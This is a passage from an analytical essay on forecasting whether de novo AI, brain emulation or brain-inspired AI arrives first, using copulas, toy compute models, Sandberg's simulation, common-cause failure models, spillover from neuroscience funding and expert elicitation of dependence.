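If the driver and the obstacles are all normally distributed and their effects add up, the two arrival dates have a Gaussian copula. Its correlation is √(*ab*), the same formula used to estimate each driver's contribution for emulation and de novo AI. Other drivers can produce copulas outside the standard families.

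### A toy model of compute growth

Suppose A needs two more tenfold increases in compute and B needs five. Compute grows tenfold either every two years or every five years, with equal probability. With fast growth, A has enough compute after 4 years and B after 10. With slow growth, A has enough after 10 years and B after 25.

Other obstacles add an independent, normally distributed error to each date, with a standard deviation of 5 years for A and 10 for B. For a given growth rate, the gap between the dates has a standard deviation of √(25 + 100), or 11.2 years. A comes first with probability Φ(6/11.2) = 0.70 if growth is fast and Φ(15/11.2) = 0.91 if it is slow. The table also gives results for smaller standard deviations of 2 and 3 years.

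| Calculation | A's average lead (years) | A first, errors of 5 and 10 years | A first, errors of 2 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 6 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Slow growth | 15 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average of the two | 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Marginals treated as independent | 10.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

For the last row, a forecaster takes the two arrival distributions from the model and treats them as independent. This gives four equally likely combinations of growth rates, with average leads for A of 6, 15, 21 and 0 years. The lead of zero comes from slow growth for A and fast growth for B, which cannot happen when both routes use the same compute.

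In the table, the mistake from assuming independence depends more on how much of the uncertainty is shared than on the total. With the larger errors, compute growth accounts for 26% of the variance in A's date and 36% of the variance in B's, and the correlation between the dates is 0.31. With the smaller errors, those shares rise to 69% and 86%, and the correlation rises to 0.77. The smaller errors make both forecasts more precise, but the mistake from assuming independence is about three times as large. A forecaster who has narrowed down each route's own obstacles therefore has more reason to model what the routes share.

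The model also gives points on its copula. With the larger errors, the probability of arrival by year 10 is 0.69 for A and 0.28 for B. The probability that both have arrived by then would be 0.20 if the two dates were independent, but averaging over the two growth rates gives 0.24, so C(0.69, 0.28) = 0.24.

Fast growth brings both dates forward, but it also shortens A's lead. Learning that compute is growing quickly should therefore raise B's chance of coming first, from 19% to 30%. This conclusion depends on measuring the errors in years. Suppose instead that the only errors are in how much compute each route needs, with standard deviations of one tenfold increase for A and two for B. A then comes first whenever it needs less compute than B, which has a probability of 0.91 whether growth is fast or slow. Treating the marginals as independent would give 0.83.

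A structural model also helps predict the effects of an intervention. Suppose, in the version with errors of 5 and 10 years, that engineers make B run on a tenth of the compute, so that it needs four tenfold increases instead of five. B's chance of coming first rises from 19% to 27%. A rule that held growth at the slower rate would instead reduce it from 19% to 9%.

With errors of 5 and 10 years, about 12% of A's probability falls before the present, and a real model would have to exclude those past dates.

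### When compute is not the bottleneck

B may also need something besides compute, such as data about the brain. Suppose this data will be ready in year 15 or year 30 with equal probability, whatever happens to compute. B's date is then the later of the dates when the compute and the data are ready, plus the same 10-year error.

Slow growth, which previously delayed B by 15 years, now delays it by 10 years if the data are ready in year 15 and not at all if they are ready in year 30. The correlation between A's date and B's falls from 0.31 to 0.11. A comes first with probability 0.93, and treating the marginals as independent introduces little error, giving 0.91. A shared driver matters less if another requirement is usually the last to be met, which is why compute contributed so little to the estimated correlation between emulation and de novo AI.

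### Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation

The "later of" rule is also at the centre of Sandberg's 2014 simulation, which models emulation alone. Each run has seven steps:

1. Draw the level of biological detail that an emulation needs, centred on a detailed model of the electrical behaviour of neurons. This sets the computing speed required.
2. Draw a budget for the computer, from $1 million to $1 billion, with equal probability for each tenfold range.
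3. Draw a future path for computing power per dollar, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. The hardware date is when the budget buys enough speed. If the curve levels off too soon, that date never comes.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious research on scanning brains and interpreting the scans begins.
5. Add the time needed for scanning, from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years. Negative values become positive.
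6. Add a separate time for neuroscience to the same starting year. This is much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the three dates.

Sandberg's median date of 2064 comes from the 80% of the 100,000 runs in which hardware became good enough. In those runs, hardware was the last requirement to arrive 56% of the time, neuroscience 35% and scanning 8%.

The scanning and neuroscience dates both depend on the starting year in step 4, so a late start delays both. Given that year, the two dates are independent. If every starting year is equally likely, their correlation is only about 0.2 to 0.3, because the time needed for neuroscience varies much more than the starting year does.

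Sandberg suggests that good scanning would probably speed up neuroscience and vice versa, another link that he left out. A stronger positive link would make emulation earlier on average. Emulation arrives only when the last requirement is met, so delays push back the average date less when they fall in the same runs than when they are spread across many.

The results depend heavily on the computing data and the curve fitted to them. When Sandberg used an older dataset, hardware never became good enough in 51% of runs, though the median date in the other runs was slightly earlier, at 2059. When he replaced the S-curve with steady exponential growth, which has no ceiling, the median moved to 2115. The exponential curve follows the slower long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000. Even in the main version, the 90% interval for computing power per dollar in 2100 covers 37 orders of magnitude.

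### Adding de novo AI to the simulation

A second route would also depend on computing power, the input that changes Sandberg's results so much. To add de novo AI, a forecaster would specify its own compute requirement and budget, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and any other obstacles. Each run would use the same path of computing power per dollar for both routes, because drawing separate paths would bring back the toy model's impossible combinations.

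The other shared drivers, such as financial conditions, machine-learning methods and wars, need the same treatment. Each run then gives two dates, and the forecaster counts how often each route comes first.

The dependence would probably be stronger for late dates than for early ones. Sandberg found that runs in which hardware came last tended to have late emulation dates, while early dates more often depended on scanning or neuroscience. Slow growth in compute would therefore link late emulation with late AI, but early emulation would reveal less about when AI arrives. A Gumbel copula has roughly this shape, and the simulation would give a reason for choosing it.

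Several inputs would need updating first:

- Sandberg's main computing data come from a 2006 paper, so they miss the growth of AI hardware since then.
- The $1 billion limit on the computer budget looks low beside today's spending on data centres.
- The largest AI clusters already exceed the estimated speed for a human brain made of simple model neurons. In runs where that much detail is enough, the hardware date has passed.
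- Twelve of the 30 years in which research could start are over, and researchers are still working towards a complete map of a mouse brain.
- The scanning step has no budget, although scanning a whole human brain would be very expensive.

With the first three changes, hardware would less often be the last requirement met than in 2014, which would weaken the link with AI. The other two would make emulation arrive later. Sandberg's dates also leave out any help from advanced AI, so they are closer to undisturbed dates than to actual ones.

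### Forecasting when one technology overtakes another

Researchers who forecast energy costs have more data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk. Each year it falls by an average amount, plus or minus a random shock that has a permanent effect. Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, by using only the data available at past dates to forecast up to 20 years ahead. Over 6,391 forecasts, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicted, once they allowed for a correlation between shocks in neighbouring years.

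They then calculated the chance that solar modules would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival. Solar's cost starts in 2013 at three times the rival's and falls by about 10% a year, while the rival's cost has no trend. The median forecasts cross after about 11 years. Applying the shortcut from the example pair to the two log costs gives the chance that solar is cheaper on any given date.

Farmer and Lafond assume the two costs are independent. If the rival's cost is as volatile as solar's, their formula gives solar a 71% chance of being cheaper after 20 years. A correlation of 0.5 between the shocks would raise this to 78%. The test on 53 technologies is good evidence for the individual forecasts, but it does not support the assumption of independence, because it checked each technology's errors separately. Farmer and Lafond themselves give the example of hard drives and transistors, which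 improved for different physical reasons but are closely linked because computers need both.

To apply this to AI, a forecaster could say that a route arrives when the cost of doing something falls below a threshold. Since a route arrives only once, the forecaster would need the distribution of the date when its cost first crosses the threshold, rather than the chance that it is cheaper than its rival on a given date, because a cost can fall below a rival's and later rise above it again. Emulation also has no series of past costs to extrapolate, though some of its parts do, such as the cost per neuron of mapping a brain.

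In *Wright meets Markowitz*, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017) study an investor who divides a fixed amount of production between two technologies. Each technology follows Wright's law, under which its cost falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. They assume that cost shocks to the two technologies are independent, except in one short section where they let the shocks be correlated because the same innovation might make both technologies cheaper. They assume values for this correlation instead of estimating it from data. A higher correlation reduces the benefit of spreading investment, since the second technology then offers less protection if the first disappoints.

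Their fixed total is a possible source of negative dependence. Production that goes to one technology does not go to the other, so a decision in favour of A lowers A's costs and leaves B's higher than they would otherwise be. Uncertainty about how investors will decide therefore pushes the two dates in opposite directions.

A more explicit way to link two costs is to divide each technology into components. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives the example of battery-powered and fuel-cell cars. Both contain batteries and electric motors, so making either kind can reduce the cost of both. Chips and image-analysis software could link the costs of AI and emulation in the same way. The forecaster still has to decide how much learning the two technologies share, and *The structure of technological learning* (2026) lists this among the uncertainties in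 cost forecasts even for variants of the same technology.

Wartime production gives a rough idea of how large the shared part of progress might be. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of American military equipment in the Second World War, when the government decided how much to produce with little regard to cost. About half of the fall in costs came from experience with the particular product, and half from a general trend over time. That trend was a shared driver if it was the same for every product, but Way and colleagues note that it could have differed between technologies.

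Their own forecasts compare the cost of switching to clean energy with the cost of keeping today's energy mix. In each simulated future, they draw one set of cost shocks, calculate the cost of both plans under those shocks, and subtract one from the other. If oil turns out to be expensive, it is expensive in both plans. A simulation of two AI routes should likewise compare their arrival dates within each simulated future.

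### Parts that fail together

Engineers have long had to model events with common causes. Suppose a power station has two pumps and needs only one. If each fails 1% of the time when needed, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But a flood or a maintenance error could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In the beta-factor model, a share β of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable both. If β is 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, roughly 11 times the figure for independent pumps.

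The closest equivalent for AI is both routes missing a deadline. If each has a 10% chance of missing it, the chance that both do is 1% if they are independent and 1.8% if β is 0.1. The beta factor helps little with the order, because it describes identical parts and does not include when they fail.

The Marshall-Olkin model adds the timing and allows the parts to differ. It has three independent random shocks. One destroys only the first part, one only the second, and one both. For AI, the third shock would be a discovery that completes both routes at once. The table keeps the arrival rates used earlier, 0.06 a year for A and 0.02 for B, and changes only how much of each rate comes from the shared shock.

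| Rate of the shared shock | A strictly first | B strictly first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the second row, A's own shock has a rate of 0.05 and B's has a rate of 0.01. The three rates add up to 0.07, and each outcome's probability is its rate divided by that total.

The ties make sense for pumps in a flood but not for AI, because even if one discovery removed the main obstacle on both routes, each team would still have to build something. Suppose the discovery adds 1 a year to A's arrival rate and 0.2 a year to B's, so the remaining work takes A about one year and B about five. A then comes first in five-sixths of the cases that were ties, and its total probability of coming first in the second row becomes 0.83. The delays also shift both arrival distributions slightly later.

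Some shocks would instead permanently stop work on both routes. If such a catastrophe has a rate of 0.01 a year, and the routes are otherwise independent, A comes first with probability 0.67, B with 0.22 and neither with 0.11. A is still three times as likely as B to come first. If the arrival rates changed over time, the ratio could change too, because a catastrophe would be more likely to prevent a later arrival than an earlier one.

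Mohtashami-Borzadaran and colleagues let the shared shock hit the two parts at different times. They draw one random number between 0 and 1, use it to set the time of the shock for the first part, and use one minus that number for the second. An early shock for one part then means a late one for the other, much as when two routes compete for a limited supply of chips. With the rates from the second row of the table, their formula gives A a 0.74 chance of coming first and B a 0.26 chance, with no ties.

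Engineers can also represent order in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would bring down a system. At an AND gate, the system fails if all the parts below the gate fail. A priority-AND gate also requires them to fail in a particular order. For example, a hospital may have a switch that turns on a spare generator when the main one stops. If the switch breaks first, the hospital loses power when the main generator fails, but if it breaks after the spare is running, the power stays on.

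A priority-AND gate requires both events, whereas a route can come first even if the other never arrives. The gate fits Bostrom's concern that emulation might come first and a second transition, to de novo AI, might follow. If g is B's density, F(t) is the probability that A has arrived by t, and the routes are independent, then

P(B first, then A, both by t) = ∫₀ᵗ g(s) × [F(t) − F(s)] ds.

If A's rate is 0.06 a year and B's is 0.02, B has a 22% chance of coming first within 25 years. The chance that B comes first and A follows within those 25 years is 13%. If the routes share a driver, the forecaster can apply the formula at each value of the driver and average the results.

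All these models are easier to use for machines than for AI. Engineers can estimate failure rates and the beta factor from records of many similar parts, and a constant failure rate is often realistic for a part in the middle of its life. But the chance that a research programme succeeds in a given year usually changes as the work advances, and there are no records of earlier arrivals from which to estimate it.

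### Hidden common factors

A structural model gives the right dependence only if its drivers include everything important that the routes share. Credit researchers tested a similar assumption with far more data than AI forecasters will have. In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) studied defaults by American companies from 1979 to 2004. They estimated each company's chance of default from its finances, its share price, interest rates and the stock market, then checked whether defaults were independent given these factors.

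To do this, they divided the 25 years into periods with the same expected number of defaults. If the observed drivers explained all the dependence, the actual numbers would vary only by chance, following a Poisson distribution. Instead, the numbers varied more than that, and some periods had more defaults than chance would explain. Either the companies shared something that the researchers had not observed, or some defaults were causing others, or the estimated chances of default were wrong.

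Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (*Frailty Correlated Default*, 2009) added a hidden factor that changes over time and affects every company. They found strong evidence for it and estimated that leaving it out could make extreme losses on a loan portfolio look ten times too small. But Lando and Nielsen (*Correlation in corporate defaults*, 2010) used nearly the same default records with a different model of each company's risk and found no significant excess clustering of defaults. Some of the apparent hidden factor may therefore have come from a poor choice of observed drivers.

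The toy model shows how much a hidden factor could matter for AI. With errors of 5 and 10 years, A comes first with probability 0.81 if the routes share only compute growth. If a hidden factor, such as public hostility to both technologies, gives the errors a correlation of 0.5, the probability rises to 0.86. If the hidden factor is rivalry and the correlation is −0.5, the probability falls to 0.77, the same as when the two arrival dates are treated as independent. A forecaster should at least report results for several values of the correlation between the errors.

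Hundreds of defaults were not enough to settle whether companies share a hidden factor, and each AI route will arrive at most once, so arrivals alone provide too little data to test for one. Annual measures of progress, such as AI benchmark scores and the cost per neuron of mapping a brain, would provide more observations. If both measures often improved faster than expected in the same years, even after allowing for compute and funding, that would suggest the model is missing a shared driver. It would be weaker evidence about the arrival dates, because the last obstacle on either route may have little to do with what those measures track.

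## When progress on one route brings the other closer

Growth in compute can speed up both routes, but work on one route can also directly help the other. A laboratory trying to emulate a brain may discover something that AI developers can use, and AI software already helps neuroscientists trace neurons. Bostrom calls this kind of link a technology coupling, meaning that developing one technology strongly tends to bring about another, either because the second needs the first or because the second is the obvious next step.

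The difference between a shared driver and a coupling matters when someone intervenes. If the routes share only chips, a donation to emulation research doesn't change the AI date. If the research also gives AI developers new ideas, the donation changes both dates. Records of past progress may not distinguish the two cases, because in both, good years for one route tend to be good years for the other. A coupling can also be much stronger in one direction.

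### Links before and after the first arrival

A coupling between the routes can change which arrives first only if it acts before either has succeeded. Help that begins once AGI exists, like the jump in rates in Freund's model, can bring emulation forward by decades, but emulation still comes second. Likewise, Eth accepts that a finished emulation might make brain-inspired AI easier to build, but by then emulation would already have come first.

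The expectation of help from AGI can affect which route arrives first, even though the help would come only after AGI. If donors believe that AGI could finish an emulation within a year or two, they have less reason to fund one now, which makes emulation less likely to come first.

An undisturbed date excludes the effects of the other route succeeding, but includes the effects of research on that route. A forecast for brain-inspired AI should therefore account for what its developers will learn from emulation laboratories, and it should change if those laboratories get much more money.

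### The spillover argument

Several writers worry that an attempt to reach emulation first would produce brain-inspired AI instead. Their argument has four steps:

1. Emulation research produces models of parts of the brain and knowledge of the algorithms it uses.
2. Some of this becomes useful for AI before anyone can emulate a whole brain.
3. AI developers can get hold of it and use it.
4. Funding emulation may therefore cause brain-inspired AI to arrive first.

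Bostrom and Eth both consider brain-inspired AI the worst of the three outcomes. It would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to align with human values, but it would lack the compassion and other values that an emulated person might keep. A funder who aimed for emulation as the safest route could end up with brain-inspired AI, when not intervening would probably have led to de novo AI.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

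In principle, engineers could copy a brain without learning how it thinks. Bostrom suggests that such emulation needs good models of small parts, such as each type of neuron, but perhaps no major new theory. Eth similarly says that brain-inspired AI needs more conceptual understanding than emulation, but less detail.

In practice it is hard to make progress on brain emulation without also helping brain-inspired AI. Nobody can copy a brain atom by atom, so researchers have to decide which biological details to leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues say that which details are necessary is a central, unresolved question, and they propose to answer it in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. The answer would also be useful to designers of brain-inspired AI.

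Progress will also be uneven. Small brains are easier to study than large ones, and fast electrical signals are easier to model than changes in gene activity over several days. Critics of emulation research infer that good models of some parts will exist long before good models of the rest, which seems right.

Brain mapping is a partial exception. The wiring of an adult's cortex largely reflects what that person has learned, much as a trained network's weights reflect its training, so it gives only indirect evidence about how the learning happened. A map would reveal more about the hypothalamus and brainstem, where many specialised circuits control things like hunger and social drives, but knowledge of those circuits is less likely to make AI more capable.

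Someone who accepts the spillover argument could still support mapping. If a complete wiring map of the human brain existed before anyone understood how the cortex learns, gaining that understanding might make brain-inspired AI and emulation possible at nearly the same time. The gap between them could still be several years, because a wiring map leaves out gene activity and many chemical signals.

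### When partial knowledge becomes useful

Brain-inspired AI can be built with only a partial understanding of the brain because, as Eth points out, its designers can fill gaps in neuroscience with their own algorithms, provided the result does the same job. An emulation has to behave like a particular brain, so nearly every part has to be right.

A working part is not always useful, though. An accurate model of a neuron may bring researchers no closer to intelligence than a transistor brings them to a chess program. But a brain also shows how to arrange the neurons, and researchers may be able to copy its simpler circuits early.

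Neuroscience has contributed only modestly to AI so far. A sceptical analysis published in 2026 lists 20 major advances in deep learning. Two, the neural network itself and the convolutional network, came directly from the study of brains. Another five have a weak connection to it, and 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The author guesses that neuroscience most likely accounts for none of the current progress in AI, but puts its expected share at about 3%.

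From this the author estimates how much $100 million of emulation funding would speed up AI. That amount is about 7% of the world's annual spending on neuroscience relevant to computation. Multiplying 7% by 3% gives 0.21% of a year, or slightly less than a day. Raising both percentages to a more generous 10% gives about four days.

In the example pair, bringing A forward by a day would raise its chance of coming first by about 0.004 percentage points. But the one-day estimate is an average for spending $100 million, and it could reflect a chance of about one in 1,800 that the money brings AI forward by five years. A human emulation might cost $10 billion. If the effect grew in proportion, spending that much would bring AI forward by 11 weeks, or by a year with the generous inputs.

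Critics of emulation research think that neuroscience has given AI little so far because it has not yet got very far, and that a project close to emulating a human would offer much more. The 2026 analysis does allow for a breakthrough, since its generous input of 10% of AI progress equals the average effect of a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years. But it treats emulation research like any other relevant neuroscience, and the critics' main claim is that emulation research is different.

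The timing of the spillover is uncertain too. AI developers would probably most like to know how brains learn over hours and days, which is also one of the hardest things for emulation researchers to discover. A human emulation that could not learn might behave convincingly for about a minute, but language models can already do more than that. If the most valuable knowledge comes near the end of the research, brain-inspired AI would have less of a head start than the critics suppose, at least if the scans are ready by then.

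### Whether AI developers would use it

Some developers, including Flourish, are already looking for ideas of this kind. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) describes a procedure for applying neuroscience, in which contributors write a standard description of the brain's parts and what each might do, and programmers then build software to match. The programmers don't have to be neuroscientists, which removes one obstacle to using the results of emulation research.

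Secrecy could slow this down, but it would be hard to maintain for the many years an emulation project would probably take. Researchers change employers, and even the news that a method works would help a rival. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that specialised startups and focused research organisations, which build shared tools and datasets, do much of the work. That might be the fastest way to an emulation, but it would make the results easier for others to use.

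But access is not enough to change the order. Brain-inspired AI would also have to arrive before de novo AI, which has far more funding and has advanced quickly with little help from neuroscience. If de novo AI is only a few years away, most of what emulation research could contribute will come too late to matter.

### How the order depends on who funds what

These considerations fit into a model with three states. In the first, nobody has partial brain models good enough for AI developers to use. In the second, such models exist. In the third, one of the routes has succeeded.

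The rates in this example are invented. De novo AI arrives at a rate of 0.06 a year in either of the first two states. Usable partial models appear at a rate of 0.02 a year. Only after these models exist can brain-inspired AI arrive, at a rate of 0.03 a year, or emulation, at 0.01.

Partial models appear before de novo AI with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25. If they do, the three rates then add up to 0.10, so emulation arrives first one time in ten. Emulation's overall chance of coming first is therefore 0.25 × 0.1 = 2.5%. The table shows the effect of tripling one or more of the rates.

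| What someone pays to triple | Emulation first | Brain-inspired AI first | De novo AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.5% | 90% |
| Progress towards partial models | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| The remaining steps to emulation | 6.3% | 6.3% | 87.5% |
| AI developers' use of partial models | 1.6% | 14.1% | 84.4% |
| Progress towards partial models and the remaining steps to emulation | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |

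Two donors could both describe their gifts as funding for emulation but affect the order of arrival differently. A donor who pays for faster partial models doubles emulation's chance of coming first, but also doubles the chance for brain-inspired AI, which was already three times as large. This gift also shortens the average wait for the first arrival from 15 years to 13.3. A donor who pays for steps that only emulation needs, such as scanning a whole human brain, raises emulation's chance by more and slightly lowers the chance for brain-inspired AI.

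Eth's candidate for a technology of the second kind is nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain. He thinks emulation probably needs them and brain-inspired AI probably doesn't. The probes would also make brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive before de novo AI, but Eth expects this effect to be smaller. Emulation and brain-inspired AI have so much in common that they should arrive close together, and a small speed-up is more likely to change the order of two arrivals when they are close.

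Whether he is right depends on how close the race is. Suppose de novo AI is expected to arrive ten years before the brain-based routes, with a standard deviation of ten years. The brain-based routes then have a 16% chance of arriving first. Probes cut the expected lead by two years, which raises that chance to 21%. Probes also bring emulation forward by two years relative to brain-inspired AI, and the gap between those two arrival dates has a standard deviation of five years.

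If emulation and brain-inspired AI were level before the probes, and the two races are independent, probes lower the chance that brain-inspired AI arrives before every other route from 7.9% to 7.3%. If brain-inspired AI was five years ahead, probes raise its chance from 13% to 15%. The spillover argument gives a reason to expect such a lead, so Eth's case for probes is weakest if that argument is right. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for people who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

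### Help from AI to emulation

AI probably helps emulation more than emulation research helps AI. Tracing software is the clearest example, and AI could also help design experiments and fit neuron models to data. But faster analysis does not shorten laboratory work. Suppose an emulation project has 20 years of work left, 12 of analysis and 8 of experiments that must be done one after another. Making the analysis ten times faster cuts the total to 9.2 years, and software could not cut it below 8 years without reducing the number of experiments.

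Much of the help may come only after AGI. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, a category that would include a conscious emulation. 89% thought such systems were unlikely to arrive before AGI. The experts also thought the first such system was more likely to be a machine-learning system than a brain simulation. The sample probably includes too many people who take the subject seriously, but that bias would probably make the forecast dates for digital minds earlier.

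The 2026 analysis also estimates how long emulation would take if AGI already existed. The author's answer is about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. Three stages have to happen largely in sequence:

- Researchers find out how neurons change as they learn. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start.
- They scan and emulate at least one mouse. Scanning destroys the brain, so if they discovered only afterwards that they had missed an important molecule, they could not go back for it.
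- They scan a human brain, cut into about 1.2 million cubes a millimetre across. Finishing in a year would take around 16,000 fast microscopes. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but the chemical preparation would still take several weeks.

This is closer to a minimum than a forecast, because it assumes that someone will spend about $10 billion on equipment and that AGI can solve the scientific problems quickly. The Metaculus forecasters who gave mind uploading a 1% chance within five years of AGI evidently expect a much longer delay. Checking an emulation could also be slow, since an error in how it learns might take months to show.

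Spending on emulation before AGI arrives would hardly shorten the wait for emulation, because AGI could quickly redo most of the earlier work. If AGI is five years away, the author guesses that everything the field does in the meantime will save about a month. An extra $100 million would be around 30% of the field's spending over that period, so it would save about nine days.

AI's help would put emulation first only if AI became good enough to do most of the emulation research and AGI then didn't arrive until the emulation was finished. Suppose emulation takes five years once AI is that good. If the wait for AGI from the same point is exponentially distributed with a mean of two years, emulation comes first with probability e^(−5/2), or 8%. If a moratorium raised the mean to ten years without slowing the emulation work, the probability would be 61%. To avoid slowing that work, the moratorium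 would have to allow the AI tools that emulation depends on.

### Hybrids

Coupled routes can also merge, and then it may be unclear which one has arrived. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, between brain-inspired AI and emulation. Software built by the method in *The whole brain architecture approach* is another intermediate case. It copies no individual, but its developers check each part against the brain so that the design does not diverge from it.

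An emulation project could become a hybrid by accident. If researchers cannot work out how some neurons behave, they can train those parts of the model until the whole works. The result might act like the scanned person for half a minute and then diverge, because it learns in a way that no human brain does. The more of the model is trained, the less reason there is to expect it to have human values. Engineers might also train an ordinary neural network to imitate a finished emulation, because the network would be cheaper to run.

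How hybrids are classified can greatly change a small probability. If a forecaster gives de novo AI an 85% chance of coming first, a hybrid 10% and a strict emulation 5%, counting hybrids as emulations triples emulation's chance to 15%. If one system counts as a success on both routes, the forecaster also has to allow for ties. The simplest approach is to give hybrids their own category.

That still requires a rule for telling a hybrid from an emulation. One possible test is to replace the scanned wiring with random wiring, repeat the training and compare the results. If the system performs just as well, its abilities came from the training, and it belongs with de novo AI however much brain data went into it. If it stops behaving like the person whose brain was scanned, at least part of that behavior came from the scan.

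## Asking forecasters about dependence, or about the order itself

Copulas and structural models both need a number for how strongly the two arrival dates depend on each other. There are no past arrivals to estimate it from, so a forecaster has to ask people. The forecaster can ask about the dependence and calculate the order from the answers, or ask directly which route people expect first.

### Four kinds of question

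The table gives four questions about the example pair, with A centred on 2035 and B on 2050. The answers follow from a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the correlation between the two dates? | 0.5 |
| If A arrives after 2035, what is the chance that B arrives after 2050? | 2/3 |
| If A arrives in 2045, when do you expect B? | Median mid-2057, quartiles mid-2050 and mid-2064 |
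| What is the chance that A arrives before B? | 0.92 |

The second question is easy to convert. With a Gaussian copula, both dates are later than their medians with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. Dividing by one half, the chance that A is later than its median, gives the conditional chance p, and solving for the correlation gives

ρ = sin(π × (p − 1/2)).

If p is 2/3, the correlation ρ is the sine of 30 degrees, or 0.5. An answer of 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.31 and a probability of 0.89 that A comes first. An answer of 0.75 gives a correlation of 0.71 and a probability of 0.96.

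Medians are a good choice for this question because people often confuse the chance of A given B with the chance of B given A, and at the medians the two are equal, so the mistake does no harm. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, list this "confusion of the inverse" among the known biases.

The third question takes more effort to answer, but it also shows the shape of the dependence. Under the Gaussian copula, learning that A will be ten years late or early moves B's median 7.5 years in the same direction. A forecaster who moves B's median only when A is late expects shared delays but no shared breakthroughs, which fits a Gumbel copula better. The question has to be about undisturbed dates, or the answer will include the effect of A's success on B.

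A variant of the third question needs no copula. The forecaster considers a few possible dates for A's arrival and, supposing A arrives on each date, gives the chance that B will not have arrived by then. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, use a rule that replaces a distribution with its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, weighted 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. A's percentiles are 2022, 2035 and 2048 (the first is in the past because the example pair ignores today's date). If the forecaster's answers are 0.96, 0.93 and 0.87, their weighted average gives a 0.92 probability that A arrives first, the same as the Gaussian copula gives at a correlation of 0.5.

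Asking forecasters about causes may help with very late dates. Werner and colleagues describe a method that Arbenz and Canestraro tried with actuaries, who found it easy. To adapt it to AI, the forecaster supposes that A arrives in the latest 10% of its range and splits the probability among possible causes. The forecaster then gives the chance that each cause would also put B in its latest 10%. Suppose the causes are a war or recession (30%), a moratorium on A (20%) and technical trouble with A (50%), and the chances for B are 50%, 5% and 10% respectively. If A is that late, the chance that B is too is 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.21, about twice what independence would give. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.3 gives the same figure.

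### How well people judge dependence

Clemen and Reilly tested 58 business students in 1997. The students saw the separate distributions of monthly returns for three pairs of financial series, but no plot of one series against the other. They judged how closely the two series in each pair moved together. The table gives their results when they simply stated a correlation.

| Pair | True correlation | Average answer | Average error |
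|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chrysler and an index of car makers | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The students ranked the pairs correctly, but a typical answer was wrong by about 0.25. Two indirect questions did no better. One gave the percentile of one series and asked for the expected percentile of the other. The other question asked for the chance that, if the first series was higher in one month than in another, the second would be too.

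An error of 0.25 is large for a correlation but has a fairly small effect on the probability of order. If a forecaster puts the correlation for the example pair at 0.3, B's estimated chance of coming first is 11%. If the true correlation is anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55, B's actual chance is between 14% and 7%.

The table also shows when averaging helps. For Chrysler and Eli Lilly, individual answers were wrong by 0.32 on average, but the average answer was wrong by only 0.08, because some students guessed too high and others too low. For the two stock indices, most students guessed too low, so averaging removed much less of the error. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging over more people generally improved accuracy much more than asking the same person in several ways.

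*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking about dependence in two experiments. Asking for a correlation gave the most accurate answers. The answers were also less scattered and did not tend to produce mathematical contradictions, and participants found the method easier than the alternatives. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with basic training in statistics, judging pairs such as height and weight or a share and its index. Questions about conditional probabilities came fourth in accuracy and were among the worst for contradictions. Questions about joint probabilities, such as the chance that both quantities fall in their lowest fifth, were the least accurate. A seven-point verbal scale from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive" did well.

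Other experiments give less support to asking for correlations directly. Werner and colleagues describe one experiment in which 14 experts judged how sulphur dioxide emissions relate to fine particles in the air over Alabama. The three most accurate experts had stated correlations directly, but conditional probabilities did better on average across the study. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because the two groups had worked with different versions of the model. In another experiment, on quantities such as male and female life expectancy, the best method was to give people a value for one quantity and ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the other. This is close to asking forecasters when B will arrive if A arrives in 2045.

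All these experiments used quantities with plenty of past data, such as people's heights, whereas nobody has seen either route to advanced AI arrive. Clemen and Reilly warn that questions comparing two cases are poorly suited to one-time events. For the two AI routes, the forecaster would have to imagine two separate worlds, suppose that A arrives earlier in the first than in the second, and give the chance that B does too. With a Gaussian copula, the question about medians should have the same answer and is much easier to understand.

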